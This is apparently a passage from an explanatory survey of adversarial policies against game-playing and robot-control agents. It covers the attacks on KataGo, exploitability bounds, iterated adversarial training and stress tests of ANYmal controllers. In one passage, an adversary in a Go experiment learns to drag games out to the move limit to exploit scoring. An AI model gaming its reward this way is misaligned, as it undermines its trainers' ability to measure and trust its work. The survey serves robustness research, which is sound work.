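On the opponent's turns, an ordinary search picks the moves that look best for the opponent. This makes sense in self-play but would be a mistake against a victim with a known weakness. Suppose the adversary can set a trap that wins if the victim overlooks it and loses if the victim replies correctly. An ordinary search assumes the correct reply and rejects the trap. If the victim overlooks it 95% of the time, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the trap is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 on average.

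Wang and colleagues changed the adversary's search so that it draws the victim's moves from the victim's own network. This takes little compute, but it treats the victim as a player that doesn't search. A more accurate version runs the victim's whole search at each of the victim's turns in the tree, which multiplies the compute by the victim's number of visits. The researchers trained their adversaries with the first version, even when the victim was searching.

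### Starting with weaker victims

The adversary's network started with random parameters and learned only from the turns on which the adversary moved, because it was meant to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. A random network loses almost every game to a strong program, which makes it hard to learn what leads to a win. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the adversary against a series of increasingly strong victims.

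KataGo's developers had published versions of the network from throughout its training. In the longer of the two main training runs, the adversary started against a small, early network and worked through 11 versions, none of which used search. It moved on each time its win rate passed 50%. After it reached the strongest network, the researchers gave the victim 2 visits per move, then 4, then 8, and so on up to 131,072. They also raised the required win rate to 75%.

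### Winning by passing

The adversary from the first run beat KataGo's strongest network in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took about 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won by exploiting a loophole in how games end.

A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. Under the scoring rules that Wang and colleagues used, an empty region counts for a player only if stones of a single colour border it. The adversary secured one corner and scattered a few stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo was far ahead. KataGo could have captured the scattered stones but passed instead. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. The adversary scored its corner, while its scattered stones kept KataGo's much larger territory from counting.

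In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and won the other 3. After its last move, it estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5% and predicted a win by about 135 points, but one move later it lost by an average of 86 points.

KataGo had trained under several sets of rules, including the ones it lost under, and it receives the rules in force as an input. The researchers had also switched off its optional features for human-style play. The loss is therefore more than a dispute about scoring, although human players would agree that the scattered stones were doomed and remove them before counting, which would give KataGo the win. A neural network can predict the final scores under these rules, since the adversary's own network did so accurately.

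The trick worked only when KataGo did little search. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to about 15%, or to 88% if the adversary used a more accurate search that took more compute. At 32 visits or more, the adversary could no longer exploit KataGo.

### The rule that stopped it

Wang and colleagues then added a rule to KataGo's code that let it pass only when it had no legal moves left outside its completely safe territory, which it would keep even if it never moved there again. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this defended version. The rule barely affected KataGo's general strength, since the defended version won 46% of games against the original.

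The rule also created a new weakness. In some positions, called seki, two opposing groups share their last empty points, and whichever player moves there first loses stones. The right choice is to pass, which the rule often forbids. In a separate training run, an adversary learned to set up such positions and consistently beat the defended KataGo, though it lost to the original version.

### Winning with a ring of stones

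When Wang and colleagues repeated their main attack against the defended program, the adversary found a different strategy. In one example they analyzed, the adversary opened so badly that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90% before the tenth move. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small group of stones that looked lost, and KataGo surrounded it with a closed ring of its own stones.

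From move 74 onwards, the adversary slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo could have saved its stones with a simple move at any time until move 189, and Wang and colleagues think that even someone with only a few months' experience might have found one. KataGo never played such a move, and the adversary captured the whole ring. In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture.

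David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that such programs have trouble judging a group that loops around and connects to itself. These groups are rare in normal play, so programs get little practice with them in self-play. Wang and colleagues found support for this by changing the colour of a single stone in a position from a real game. The change broke the ring but kept the same best move and shifted the score by no more than a point. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently. The difference was clearest in a few parts of one late layer of the network. As with the blinded runner, a small controlled change to the input showed what the adversary was exploiting.

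### How much does search help?

The ring strategy, which Wang and colleagues call the cyclic attack, also worked against the original KataGo without the passing rule. The adversary always used 600 visits per move:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Against the defended version with 4,096 visits, the adversary won 95.7% of games, so its success didn't depend on the rule.

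The last two rows are less certain. With 50 games, a measured win rate of 72% is compatible with a true rate between about 58% and 84%. To finish the games in a reasonable time, the researchers also ran KataGo's largest searches on 1,024 parallel threads, which tends to weaken play for a given number of visits. Still, 10 million visits is far more than anyone uses in practice, and takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

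The games are rarely close. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes eight sample games against KataGo with 10 million visits. The adversary won six by between 89.5 and 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5. It gives up most of the board to set up the capture, so it loses badly if the capture fails.

More search makes KataGo harder to beat. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But these positions came from an earlier version of the adversary. The final version had trained against victims that search much more, and its captures came about 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape, compared with 6.4 for the earlier version.

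Detecting a longer trap takes a deeper search. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move after 1 billion. The adversary doesn't need to search nearly as much. Giving it more than 600 visits didn't raise its win rate and may have lowered it.

### What the attack cost

Training the cyclic adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo needed at least 15,881 days, so the adversary used about 14% of that estimate. An earlier version of the adversary had already won 94% of its games against the defended KataGo with 4,096 visits, using 7.6% of KataGo's training compute.

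Most of this compute went to running the victim. The adversary played about 1 million training games, less than 2% as many as KataGo had played, but in the later games KataGo searched thousands of positions before each move. A victim that searches more positions therefore takes more compute to attack, and is also harder to beat. A well-funded research group could supply the compute for this attack, but it is much more than the eight hours on four processor cores needed for a humanoid adversary.

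### What a win proves

Nobody can compute KataGo's exploitability exactly, because Go has too many positions to find a best response. But a best response does at least as well as any opponent found so far, so every successful adversary gives a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability.

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the two players take each colour equally often, the value of the game is 0 by symmetry. With 4,096 visits, KataGo won 2.7% of its games against the adversary and lost 97.3%, for an average score of −0.946. Its exploitability is therefore at least about 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. With 10 million visits, the bound is about 0.44.

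In the humanoid game, self-play had not reached a Nash equilibrium between the runner and its normal blocker. At an equilibrium, no other blocker could have won more than about 47% of games against that runner, but the adversary won 86%.

A failed attack proves much less than a successful one, because a different attack may still work. The passing adversary lost every game to the defended KataGo, but the cyclic adversary later won all 1,048 of its games against the same program playing without search. Gleave and colleagues retrained a victim against its adversary, and KataGo's developers trained their program on positions from the cyclic attack, but further attacks succeeded in both cases.

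The Go results also form a cycle. KataGo beats professionals and the adversary beats KataGo, but a member of the research team who was a novice at Go beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues put the adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and earned a rating typical of a beginner. It still predicted its opponents' moves as if it were playing KataGo, which may have lost it some games, but the researchers doubt that a better model of human players would have helped much.

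Because of this cycle, no single ranking can describe the strength of all the players. Elo ratings, for example, give each player one number, and the player with the higher number should usually win. No set of numbers can put KataGo above the novice, the adversary above KataGo and the novice above the adversary. KataGo can be far ahead of every general-purpose player and still lose to one that has specialised in beating it. Some researchers had argued that real games become less cyclic as players improve, so self-play would have trouble with cycles mainly early in training. That may still hold among players who are all trying to play well in general.

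It is unclear from the wins alone how much this weakness matters outside the experiment. The cyclic attack also worked on some other Go programs, and people learned to use it, which is some evidence that the weakness is not specific to one network.

### Approximate best responses

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) developed a similar method to estimate how much a perfect opponent could win from an agent. Poker researchers had long wanted to know this about their programs. They can compute it exactly for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has roughly 10^14 decision points, but not for Go, which has about 10^170. Timbers and colleagues train a network to approximate the best response. Like the Go attack, their method freezes the agent being measured and uses that agent's policy to predict its moves during the search.

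Their method also handles games with hidden information. In poker, the opponent's cards are hidden, but the opponent's policy is known, so the method can use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each hand is, given the bets so far. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand, and raises 80% of the time with a strong one and 20% with a weak one. After a raise, the probability of a strong hand is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. The search then samples hands with these probabilities.

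Timbers and colleagues checked how close the lower bound comes to the true value in games where the exact answer was available. Against an opponent that plays limit hold'em at random, exact best responses would win 8.8 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). The learned responses won 7.96, about 90% of this, while an older method that values positions with a hand-written rule won only 5.69. In several smaller games, the learned responses came within a few per cent of the exact result. But a random player is easy to exploit, and the bound could be much looser against a strong agent whose weaknesses are rare.

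The same method also found weaknesses in AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for Go and other board games. Wang and colleagues report that the attack won 90% of Go games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits. These rates are lower than the cyclic adversary's, but the victims were different programs, so the rates don't show which attack is better. The strength of AlphaZero with 800 visits is also uncertain, as Wang and colleagues' estimates range from the top 300 human players to slightly better than any human. KataGo with 10 million visits is well beyond that range, so the later attack on it is stronger evidence that superhuman play doesn't remove such weaknesses.

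In practice, the adversaries differed mainly in the victims they trained against. Both groups gradually increased how much the victim searched, but Wang and colleagues also started with early versions of KataGo. They then blocked the first weakness they found and attacked again. Without that step, they might have stopped at the passing trick, which a small amount of search defeats.

### Attacks on teams and attacks by bystanders

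The humanoid and Go attacks involve a single victim, and the adversary can observe the full state of the game. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) considers an adversary that faces a team, such as a group of drones, and can observe only some of its members at a time. The adversary learns a separate policy for each possible number of visible victims, so a team of three requires four policies, from none visible to all three. During the attack, it switches between them as victims come into view or disappear. Some cases occur too rarely to provide enough training data, so neighbouring cases share theirs. In two simulated team contests, one of them a predator-prey chase, this method worked better than that of Gleave and colleagues.

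In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use neutral agents as adversaries. These agents, such as other cars on a road, share the victims' environment but take no part in the victims' task.

A bystander can't simply earn the negative of the victim's reward, because it doesn't know what that reward is. Peng and colleagues instead list ways in which the victim could fail, such as suffering damage or running out of time, and reward the adversary for progress towards each:

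reward = w₁ · damage + w₂ · delay

The attacker sets the weights w₁ and w₂ by hand for each task. Since a bystander may not be able to observe damage and delay as they happen, a second network estimates the reward at each step from what the adversary can observe. It learns by comparing the sum of its estimates over an episode with a final score based on whether the victims failed.

Peng and colleagues tested the attack in the strategy game StarCraft II and in a driving simulator. The table gives the victims' success rates:

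| Task | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, one soldier against one | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft, one large unit against 30 small ones | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft, eight soldiers against eight | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft, mixed teams of ten | 96% | 0% |
| Motorway, three victim cars | 100% | 12% |
| Junction, one victim car | 72% | 28% |

These large drops could be due to a flaw in the victims' policies or to simple obstruction. Both driving tasks included three adversarial cars, which could delay or hit almost any driver at a junction. Replacing them with cars that move at random or stand still would help to distinguish the two explanations, as similar controls did in the humanoid games.

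The results also can't bound exploitability the way the Go results do. In a zero-sum game, an optimal policy guarantees at least the value of the game against every opponent, so any loss beyond that value comes from a flaw in the policy. Driving is not zero-sum, because drivers normally want to avoid a crash and rely on each other to do so. Gleave and colleagues kept to zero-sum games because even an optimal policy may be exploitable in a setting like this.

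## Can an agent be trained until no new adversary beats it?

Training an agent against an adversary can protect it from that adversary but leave it vulnerable to a new one. Gleave and colleagues retrained a humanoid runner that had lost about 87% of its games to a blocker that lay on the ground. After retraining, the runner lost only about 10% of its games to that blocker. They then froze the runner and trained a new adversary against it, which won at least as often as the first one had before the retraining.

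### Retraining the runner

Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner in two ways. In the first, it played only against the adversary and learned to win, but it lost the ability to get past a normal blocker, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores all its skills in the same weights, and each update changes them to suit the latest games. If none of those games includes a normal blocker, the updates can overwrite the skill of getting past one.

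In the second version, the runner faced either the adversary or a normal blocker, chosen at random for each game. The runner kept most of its old skill, though the normal blocker won 57% of games, up from 48% before retraining. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner may have relied on cues that help against a normal blocker but that an adversary can easily manipulate. If so, a runner that stops using those cues becomes harder to confuse but slightly worse at dodging.

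The new adversaries also lay on the ground, but they won by tripping the runner, whereas the first adversary won without touching it. Retraining may therefore have made the runner harder to confuse but left it vulnerable to tripping. The experiment included only one round of retraining, so it couldn't show whether more rounds would eventually leave no weaknesses for an adversary to exploit.

### What would count as robust play in Go?

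In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences for Go programs. Go should be a favourable case because the programs play far better than people, the adversary can make only legal moves, and the game is zero-sum, so the best possible player would also be impossible to exploit. The researchers also knew to defend first against the cyclic attack, which captures a ring of KataGo's stones and which even a novice can learn to prevent.

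Tseng and colleagues judged the defended programs in three ways:

- **Human mistakes.** A robust program should never lose through a blunder that a reasonably skilled person would avoid.
- **The cost of an attack.** An adversary should need a lot of computing power to train, compared with what the program itself needed.
- **The benefit of search.** A robust program should correct its mistakes when it has more time to think. Against the strongest adversaries, the defended programs needed more search to win than they needed against copies of themselves limited to 512 visits.

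### Starting games from cyclic positions

KataGo's developers had already begun the first defence in December 2022. They started 0.08% of the program's self-play games from handwritten positions based on the cyclic attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent as Go players found more examples. By May 2023, the network, playing without search, won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original cyclic adversary, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, whereas the undefended network had lost every such game.

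New adversaries still beat the retrained networks. Wang and colleagues trained the first adversary in the table, and Tseng and colleagues trained the others. The last column also counts the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from.

| KataGo network | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
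| May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and predicts that it will take one back. But the rules forbid taking it back because that would repeat an earlier board position, and the delay brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its input marks the moves that the rule forbids. The sacrifice would not have helped KataGo even without the rule.

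While training the gift adversary, Tseng and colleagues had to fix a loophole in their set-up. The adversary had learned to drag out games until they reached a limit of about 900 moves, when the training program scored the unfinished board. At one point, 59% of games ended this way. The researchers first counted these games as losses, which cut the share to 22%. They then made the penalty larger than the one for an ordinary heavy defeat, and the share fell to zero.

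In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the new cyclic attack to the training games. By May, the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary from May 2023 for the equivalent of another 293 days on one V100 graphics processor. It learned to set up a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

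The defence made attacks harder. The undefended KataGo had lost 72% of games even at 10 million visits. The cyclic adversary trained against the December 2023 network also built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that the network had fewer weaknesses left to exploit. But the developers could train against each attack only after someone had found it.

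### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence automates this process. Tseng and colleagues started with the undefended KataGo and its original cyclic adversary, then repeated two steps nine times:

1. Train the victim further, with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself.
2. Freeze the victim and train the adversary further until it wins most games at a chosen number of visits or uses up its compute budget.

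This is similar to RARL, but each player trains for much longer before they switch. The self-play games help the victim keep its general skill, as the normal blocker did for the runner. The victim's training data also included games from every earlier round. As a result, each victim could usually beat the adversary it had just trained against and all the earlier ones, if it searched at least 16 positions per move.

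In rounds five, six and eight, the new adversary did poorly against the victim once the victim used 16 visits or more. But the ninth adversary beat the victims from every round, including those three, even when they used many visits, so the earlier adversaries' poor results did not show that the defence was working. The researchers think the weaker adversaries had got stuck during training.

Tseng and colleagues also trained two new adversaries against the final victim. Neither had played against any of the intermediate versions.

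| Adversary | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute, as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth-round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Ninth-round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| New, "atari" | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| New, "atari" | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| New, "stalling" | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| New, "stalling" | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

In Go, a stone is in atari if the opponent can capture it on the next move. The atari adversary leaves many of its stones in atari while the victim builds a large ring around some of them. The adversary then threatens to cut the ring at one of its weaker links. The victim should capture one of the exposed stones, but it protects the link instead and loses the whole ring.

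Eight times as much search almost eliminated both new attacks, but this doesn't mean the victim is safe at 4,096 visits. The ninth-round adversary trained only against victims with up to 512 visits, yet it won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Training progress is also hard to predict. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred processor-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The atari adversary had stopped improving when its training ended, but more training might have led to a similar jump.

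The defended program had also become weaker in general. It lost 66% of its games against the undefended KataGo it started from, with 4,096 visits on each side. In theory, though, a Go program can become robust without losing general strength.

### Replacing the convolutional network

The cyclic attack also works on several other strong Go programs, including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt. These programs probably all use convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbouring patches. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe that fails on very large groups. A transformer, by contrast, can directly compare distant parts of the board.

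To test this explanation, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a transformer and trained the new program from scratch on its own self-play games. Training took 563 processor-days. They estimate that with 32,768 visits the program played about as well as the best humans. It won two of three games against professionals.

The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, although it had never played against one. After another 409 processor-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Its training, including the earlier stage, used more than four times as much compute as the transformer's. The adversary was still very weak by normal standards, so its wins didn't come from better all-round play.

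As a control, the researchers trained a small convolutional program in the same way. The adversary trained against the transformer beat this program too, which suggests that the adversary wasn't exploiting something specific to transformers. Both programs became vulnerable early in training, and further training made them stronger but also more vulnerable to the original adversary. The convolutional program became vulnerable at a lower level of play, so the transformer may have a slight advantage.

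*ResTNet* (2024) tested a hybrid of the two designs, on the theory that a program needs to see the whole board to handle rings. According to Tseng and colleagues' summary of the results, the hybrid played better than a convolutional network of similar size and was harder to fool, but it still failed in some cyclic positions.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has continued to improve since these tests. The KataGo training site announced a strong new network in March 2026 and a larger one in April, and volunteers were still contributing over 100,000 training games a week that summer. KataGo's developers have also released a transformer design. The Go analysis service AI Sensei reports in its post *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that this design gives much stronger analysis at nearly the same speed.

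These announcements concern playing strength, not resistance to attack. The site's ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, none of which is trained to exploit its opponent, so a network could rise in the ratings and still have the same weakness. The win rates from 2024 may not apply to the current networks, but the earlier transformer test gives little reason to expect that the new design alone has removed the weakness.

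### Why defending against a known attack is easier

Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 processor-days, about 18 times the 282 spent training the victims. The difference was largest in the fourth round, when the victim took 8 processor-days and the adversary took 1,195. The researchers later concluded that a better training schedule could have saved 420 of those days.

A fixed adversary keeps producing similar positions, so the victim can learn to handle them without learning why they are dangerous. The next adversary then searches for a position the victim hasn't learned to handle. All nine adversaries in the iterated experiment used a ring, but they varied its size, its location and the group inside it. A person would see these as versions of the same trick and could usually counter them by capturing the inner group before the adversary captures the ring. The networks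 had to learn many of the versions separately.

The experiments rule out weak play and lack of exposure to cyclic positions as explanations. Convolution isn't necessary for the vulnerability either, although a much deeper transformer might avoid it. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that plays against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so neither side learns to exploit the other's mistakes. They haven't tested this directly, and the cause could be a more general limitation of deep learning.

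The gift and atari attacks may work for a different reason. A commenter on *Beyond the board exploring AI robustness through Go*, a post about the research, suggested that these attacks place the disaster too many moves ahead for the network to detect. This would explain why more search helps so much against both attacks, but it is less convincing for the cyclic attacks that still work at 65,536 visits.

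If attacks took less compute to find, a victim could train against many more of them. Tseng and colleagues suggest latent adversarial training, in which the adversary changes the victim's internal signals directly instead of finding moves that produce the same effect. They also suggest finding ways for the victim to learn more from each attack. They did not test either idea in Go.

### Training against a population

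If self-play leaves blind spots because the opponents are too similar, a more varied set of opponents might help. Gleave and colleagues proposed adding new opponents to a pool throughout training and making the agent face each one for a long time.

*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) is a more systematic version of this idea. It keeps a list of policies for each player and repeats three steps. It first measures how each policy on one list does against each policy on the other. It then calculates the equilibrium of this smaller game, which gives each player a mixture of the policies on their list. Finally, it trains a best response to each player's mixture and adds it to the opponent's list.

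In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both lists contain only "always play rock". The best response is to play paper. With rock and paper on both lists, the equilibrium is to play paper, so the best response becomes scissors. With all three on the lists, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no response can do better than break even. An agent that trained only against its latest opponent would cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

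This works because the best responses are easy to find. If training never discovered scissors, the method would stop at paper and wrongly appear to have finished. In Go, finding each response could take as much compute as finding an adversary did in the iterated experiment.

*League training*, which DeepMind used for the strategy game StarCraft II, gives agents different roles. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) describes three: a main agent that trains mostly against past versions of itself, a main exploiter that trains only against the latest main agent, and a league exploiter that trains against the league's whole history. In the version in *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023), the main agent more often faces opponents it can't yet beat. The exploiter starts afresh in each generation, which may help it find a new weakness instead of refining an old one.

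### Exploiters in a fighting game

*FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods in the fighting game Street Fighter II. Both players used the same character, and the agents took screen images as input. After training, the researchers froze the highest-rated agent from each method and trained a new opponent, called an exploiter, against each one until the exploiter stopped improving. They did this separately for agents on the left and right of the screen, with three random seeds.

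| How the victim trained | Exploiter's win rate, victim on left | Exploiter's win rate, victim on right |
|---|---|---|
| Against the game's built-in opponent | 99% | 99% |
| Both players learning at once | 96% | 91% |
| Both learning, at different speeds | 96% | 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 100% | 95% |
| PSRO | 97% | 88% |
| League training | 94% | 94% |

Fictitious self-play trains each player against a mixture of its opponent's past policies. Since the two sides have the same character and moves, an unexploitable agent should lose no more than about half its games, but none of the methods came close to that. PSRO and league training did slightly better than training against the built-in opponent, but the results varied by up to five percentage points between seeds.

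League training produced the highest-rated agent on the left and PSRO the highest-rated on the right, so the two methods improved general play much more clearly than they reduced exploitability. Finding a weakness also didn't require another learning algorithm, since people could beat the trained agents fairly consistently by guarding and using well-timed low kicks.

These tests don't show what either method could achieve with much more training. The game's built-in opponent could still beat most of the agents in the comparison, and on the right it had a higher rating than all of them. League training also used about 14 times as many steps as the simplest two-player method. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the same group, reprints the 2024 figures and adds no newer round of these tests.

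### Equilibrium methods and guarantees

Another approach aims for the equilibrium directly. In games like rock-paper-scissors, two learning players can keep circling around the equilibrium without reaching it. DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, reduces this circling by penalising each player for moving too far from a reference policy. Once the players' policies stop changing, they become the new reference and the process repeats. In theory, these policies converge to an equilibrium of the original game.

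Tseng and colleagues consider this approach promising because it has worked in Stratego, which has a far larger game tree than Go. They also mention counterfactual regret minimisation, which repeatedly shifts each player towards the actions that would have done better in past rounds. Programs built on it have beaten professional poker players. But KataGo also beat ordinary opponents and still lost to the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues didn't test either method, or PSRO, against that attack.

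A guarantee would have to cover every possible opponent, including those that nobody has trained. Calculating this exactly is infeasible for Go. For robots, Gleave and colleagues point to methods for verifying that a controller withstands any disturbance within set limits, or for designing one that does. These methods are practical only for simple systems in which the adversary controls few variables.

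A developer could also defend an agent by updating it while an adversary is still learning to exploit it, as Tseng and colleagues suggest. The attacker might then need to start again before finding a reliable strategy. But this conflicts with the usual practice of freezing safety-critical systems after testing.

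## Are the failures representative or only exploitable quirks?

A developer who retrains a system against one adversary after another needs to know which failures are worth repairing. The developer can't tell this from the adversary's win rate, because an adversary may win nearly every time whether it has found a general weakness or a quirk of one network. Five questions about the failure itself are more informative.

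### Five tests

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Could the disturbance occur in use? | This failure can happen, though perhaps very rarely | This exact failure won't happen, but its cause may produce others |
| Could a competent agent have avoided the failure? | The policy is at fault | The situation was hopeless, so the failure reveals little about the policy |
| Does the attack work on other agents, or for other attackers? | The weakness is probably not peculiar to one network or one adversary | The weakness may be peculiar to them, or the adversary's version of the attack may be too specific to carry over |
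| Does the cause survive a repair? | The weakness is broader than the examples used to repair it | The weakness was narrow, or the repair removed its real cause |
| Would a sensible opponent behave this way? | The system may meet this behaviour wherever others pursue their own goals | Only a malfunction or a saboteur would produce it |

A failure can be representative because of its likelihood or its cause. To judge whether it will happen at all, we can ask whether the disturbances are plausible and the opponents sensible. To learn about its cause, we can ask whether the failure is avoidable, whether it transfers and whether it can be repaired. The answers to these five questions don't give the probability that the failure will occur.

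If a person or a repaired version of the policy copes with the same situation even once, the original policy's failure was avoidable. The failure may still have been avoidable if no such agent has been found.

Repairs are harder to interpret. If a new adversary defeats the repaired policy in much the same way, the repair fixed the examples but not their cause. But a failure that disappears for good may have been a serious defect rather than a quirk. It helps to check whether the repaired policy is also better at handling ordinary disturbances that weren't used in the repair.

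### A four-legged robot that random pushes didn't topple

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), Shi, Zhang and colleagues attacked two learned controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The simpler controller receives the robot's joint positions, speeds and orientation, but no information about the ground ahead. In simulation, the robot used this controller to walk across flat ground at 0.4 metres per second while an adversary pushed its body horizontally with up to 100 newtons in each direction.

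The researchers also ran four standard stress tests with pushes up to the same limit: a constant random push, a random push that changed every two seconds, a full-strength push that changed direction every two seconds, and a single knock lasting 0.2 seconds. None of these made the robot fall in 1,000 trials, while the adversary made it fall every time.

Both results can be right. If the robot doesn't fall in 1,000 trials, we can be 95% confident only that such pushes topple it less than about 0.3% of the time. The adversary receives the same inputs as the controller and can change its push at every control step, so it can time each push to the robot's stride. Timing matters because a walking robot has a smaller base of support at some points in its stride, and a foot that has just landed can slip, as *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) explains.

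Pushes of this size are plausible, but nothing in ordinary use adjusts them from moment to moment in response to the state of the robot's joints. The robot is therefore unlikely to fall in exactly this way, and how much the fall matters depends on its cause.

In one experiment, Shi and colleagues created a known weakness in the simple controller by training it with random pushes from roughly ahead and behind, but never from the side. The first adversary toppled the robot by pushing it sideways. After retraining, the robot resisted pushes in that direction, but a second adversary toppled it by pushing the other way. After another round of retraining, it resisted both. Steady sideways pushes without clever timing also exposed the original weakness, so triggering it did not require the adversary's contrived attack.

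### The controller from the DARPA challenge

The other controller is a much harder target. A team used it in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition held in tunnels and caves, and won. It has a memory and scans the height of the ground around the robot, and it rarely failed in the field. Shi and colleagues let the adversary interfere in three ways, within limits based on their experience with real robots:

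| What the adversary could change | Limit |
|---|---|
| Commanded speed, forwards and sideways | ±0.5 m/s |
| Commanded turning speed | ±0.5 rad/s |
| The robot's estimate of its own orientation | ±3° |
| Force on the feet | ±15 N |

Each disturbance took at least 0.2 seconds to rise from zero to its maximum. A further penalty discouraged the adversary's network from responding sharply to small changes in its inputs. Without that penalty, adversaries tended to jump between the two extremes, which real sensor errors seldom do.

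The adversary's reward also differed from the one in RARL. The adversary lost a point for every step the robot stayed up and gained smaller amounts for tilting the robot, shaking it or overloading its joints. In a comparison, an adversary that received the negative of the walking reward made the robot track its commands badly but never made it fall.

Within these limits, no adversary could topple the robot with commands, orientation errors or foot forces alone, but any two together were enough. Such combinations are realistic. *SafeFall* (2025), a study of falls in humanoid robots, identifies six main causes from hardware experiments and finds that real falls typically involve several at once, such as a drifting sensor and an outside force.

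Shi and colleagues then tried the attack on the real robot, using only commands and orientation errors because they couldn't reproduce the simulated foot forces. With orientation errors of up to 3°, the robot lost its balance, and the researchers stopped the test before the robot hit the ground. When they scaled the errors down to 2°, it stayed up. The simulated robot had the same threshold, so the failure wasn't an artefact of the simulator.

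The threshold is close to the errors that occur in normal operation. On flat indoor ground, the robot's own orientation estimate differed from motion-capture measurements by almost 3°, and these errors tend to grow on slippery or uneven ground. A disturbance of this size is therefore plausible, and the hardware test confirms that it can cause a fall. Neither result shows how often natural errors would coincide with awkward commands in the way the adversary arranged.

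### What the repair changed

To repair the controller, Shi and colleagues trained it further in simulation and replaced the usual random disturbances with the learned adversary 5% of the time. They kept this share low because frequent attacks could make the robot too cautious. A new adversary then failed to topple the repaired robot, both in simulation and on hardware, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The repair hardly affected ordinary walking, changing the average error in following speed commands by no more than 0.008 metres per second on four types of terrain.

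The same robot avoided the original falls with a slightly different policy, so a competent controller could have avoided them. This doesn't prove that no attack remains. In Go, for example, some adversaries failed against a retrained program only because their own training had stalled.

The most useful evidence about the cause comes from demonstrations on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress. When the researchers disturbed the robot on these surfaces, the original controller quickly lost its balance, while the repaired one recovered. Neither surface was one of the adversary's disturbances. If the repair had only taught the robot to resist a particular pattern of false readings, it shouldn't have helped on a slippery board. The demonstrations didn't include success rates, so they suggest that the adversarial failures and ordinary falls share a cause, but don't measure how many ordinary falls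 the repair prevents.

### Can people find the same weakness?

Shi and colleagues also asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to try to topple a simulated robot running the simpler controller. Each had five minutes to push the robot and change its sideways and turning commands using joysticks. Only three succeeded. Their attacks took between 4.0 and 11.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 seconds for an adversary the researchers had restricted to slower inputs and less information.

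The weakness therefore doesn't depend entirely on a machine's precision, but even people trying to cause a fall rarely succeeded. Careless handling would presumably cause falls even less often.

Shi and colleagues also trained an adversary that toppled a simulated Unitree A1, another four-legged robot, whose controller plans its movements from an explicit physical model. This shows that weaknesses of this kind aren't confined to neural networks. Because the attack was new, the result isn't evidence that the original one transfers.

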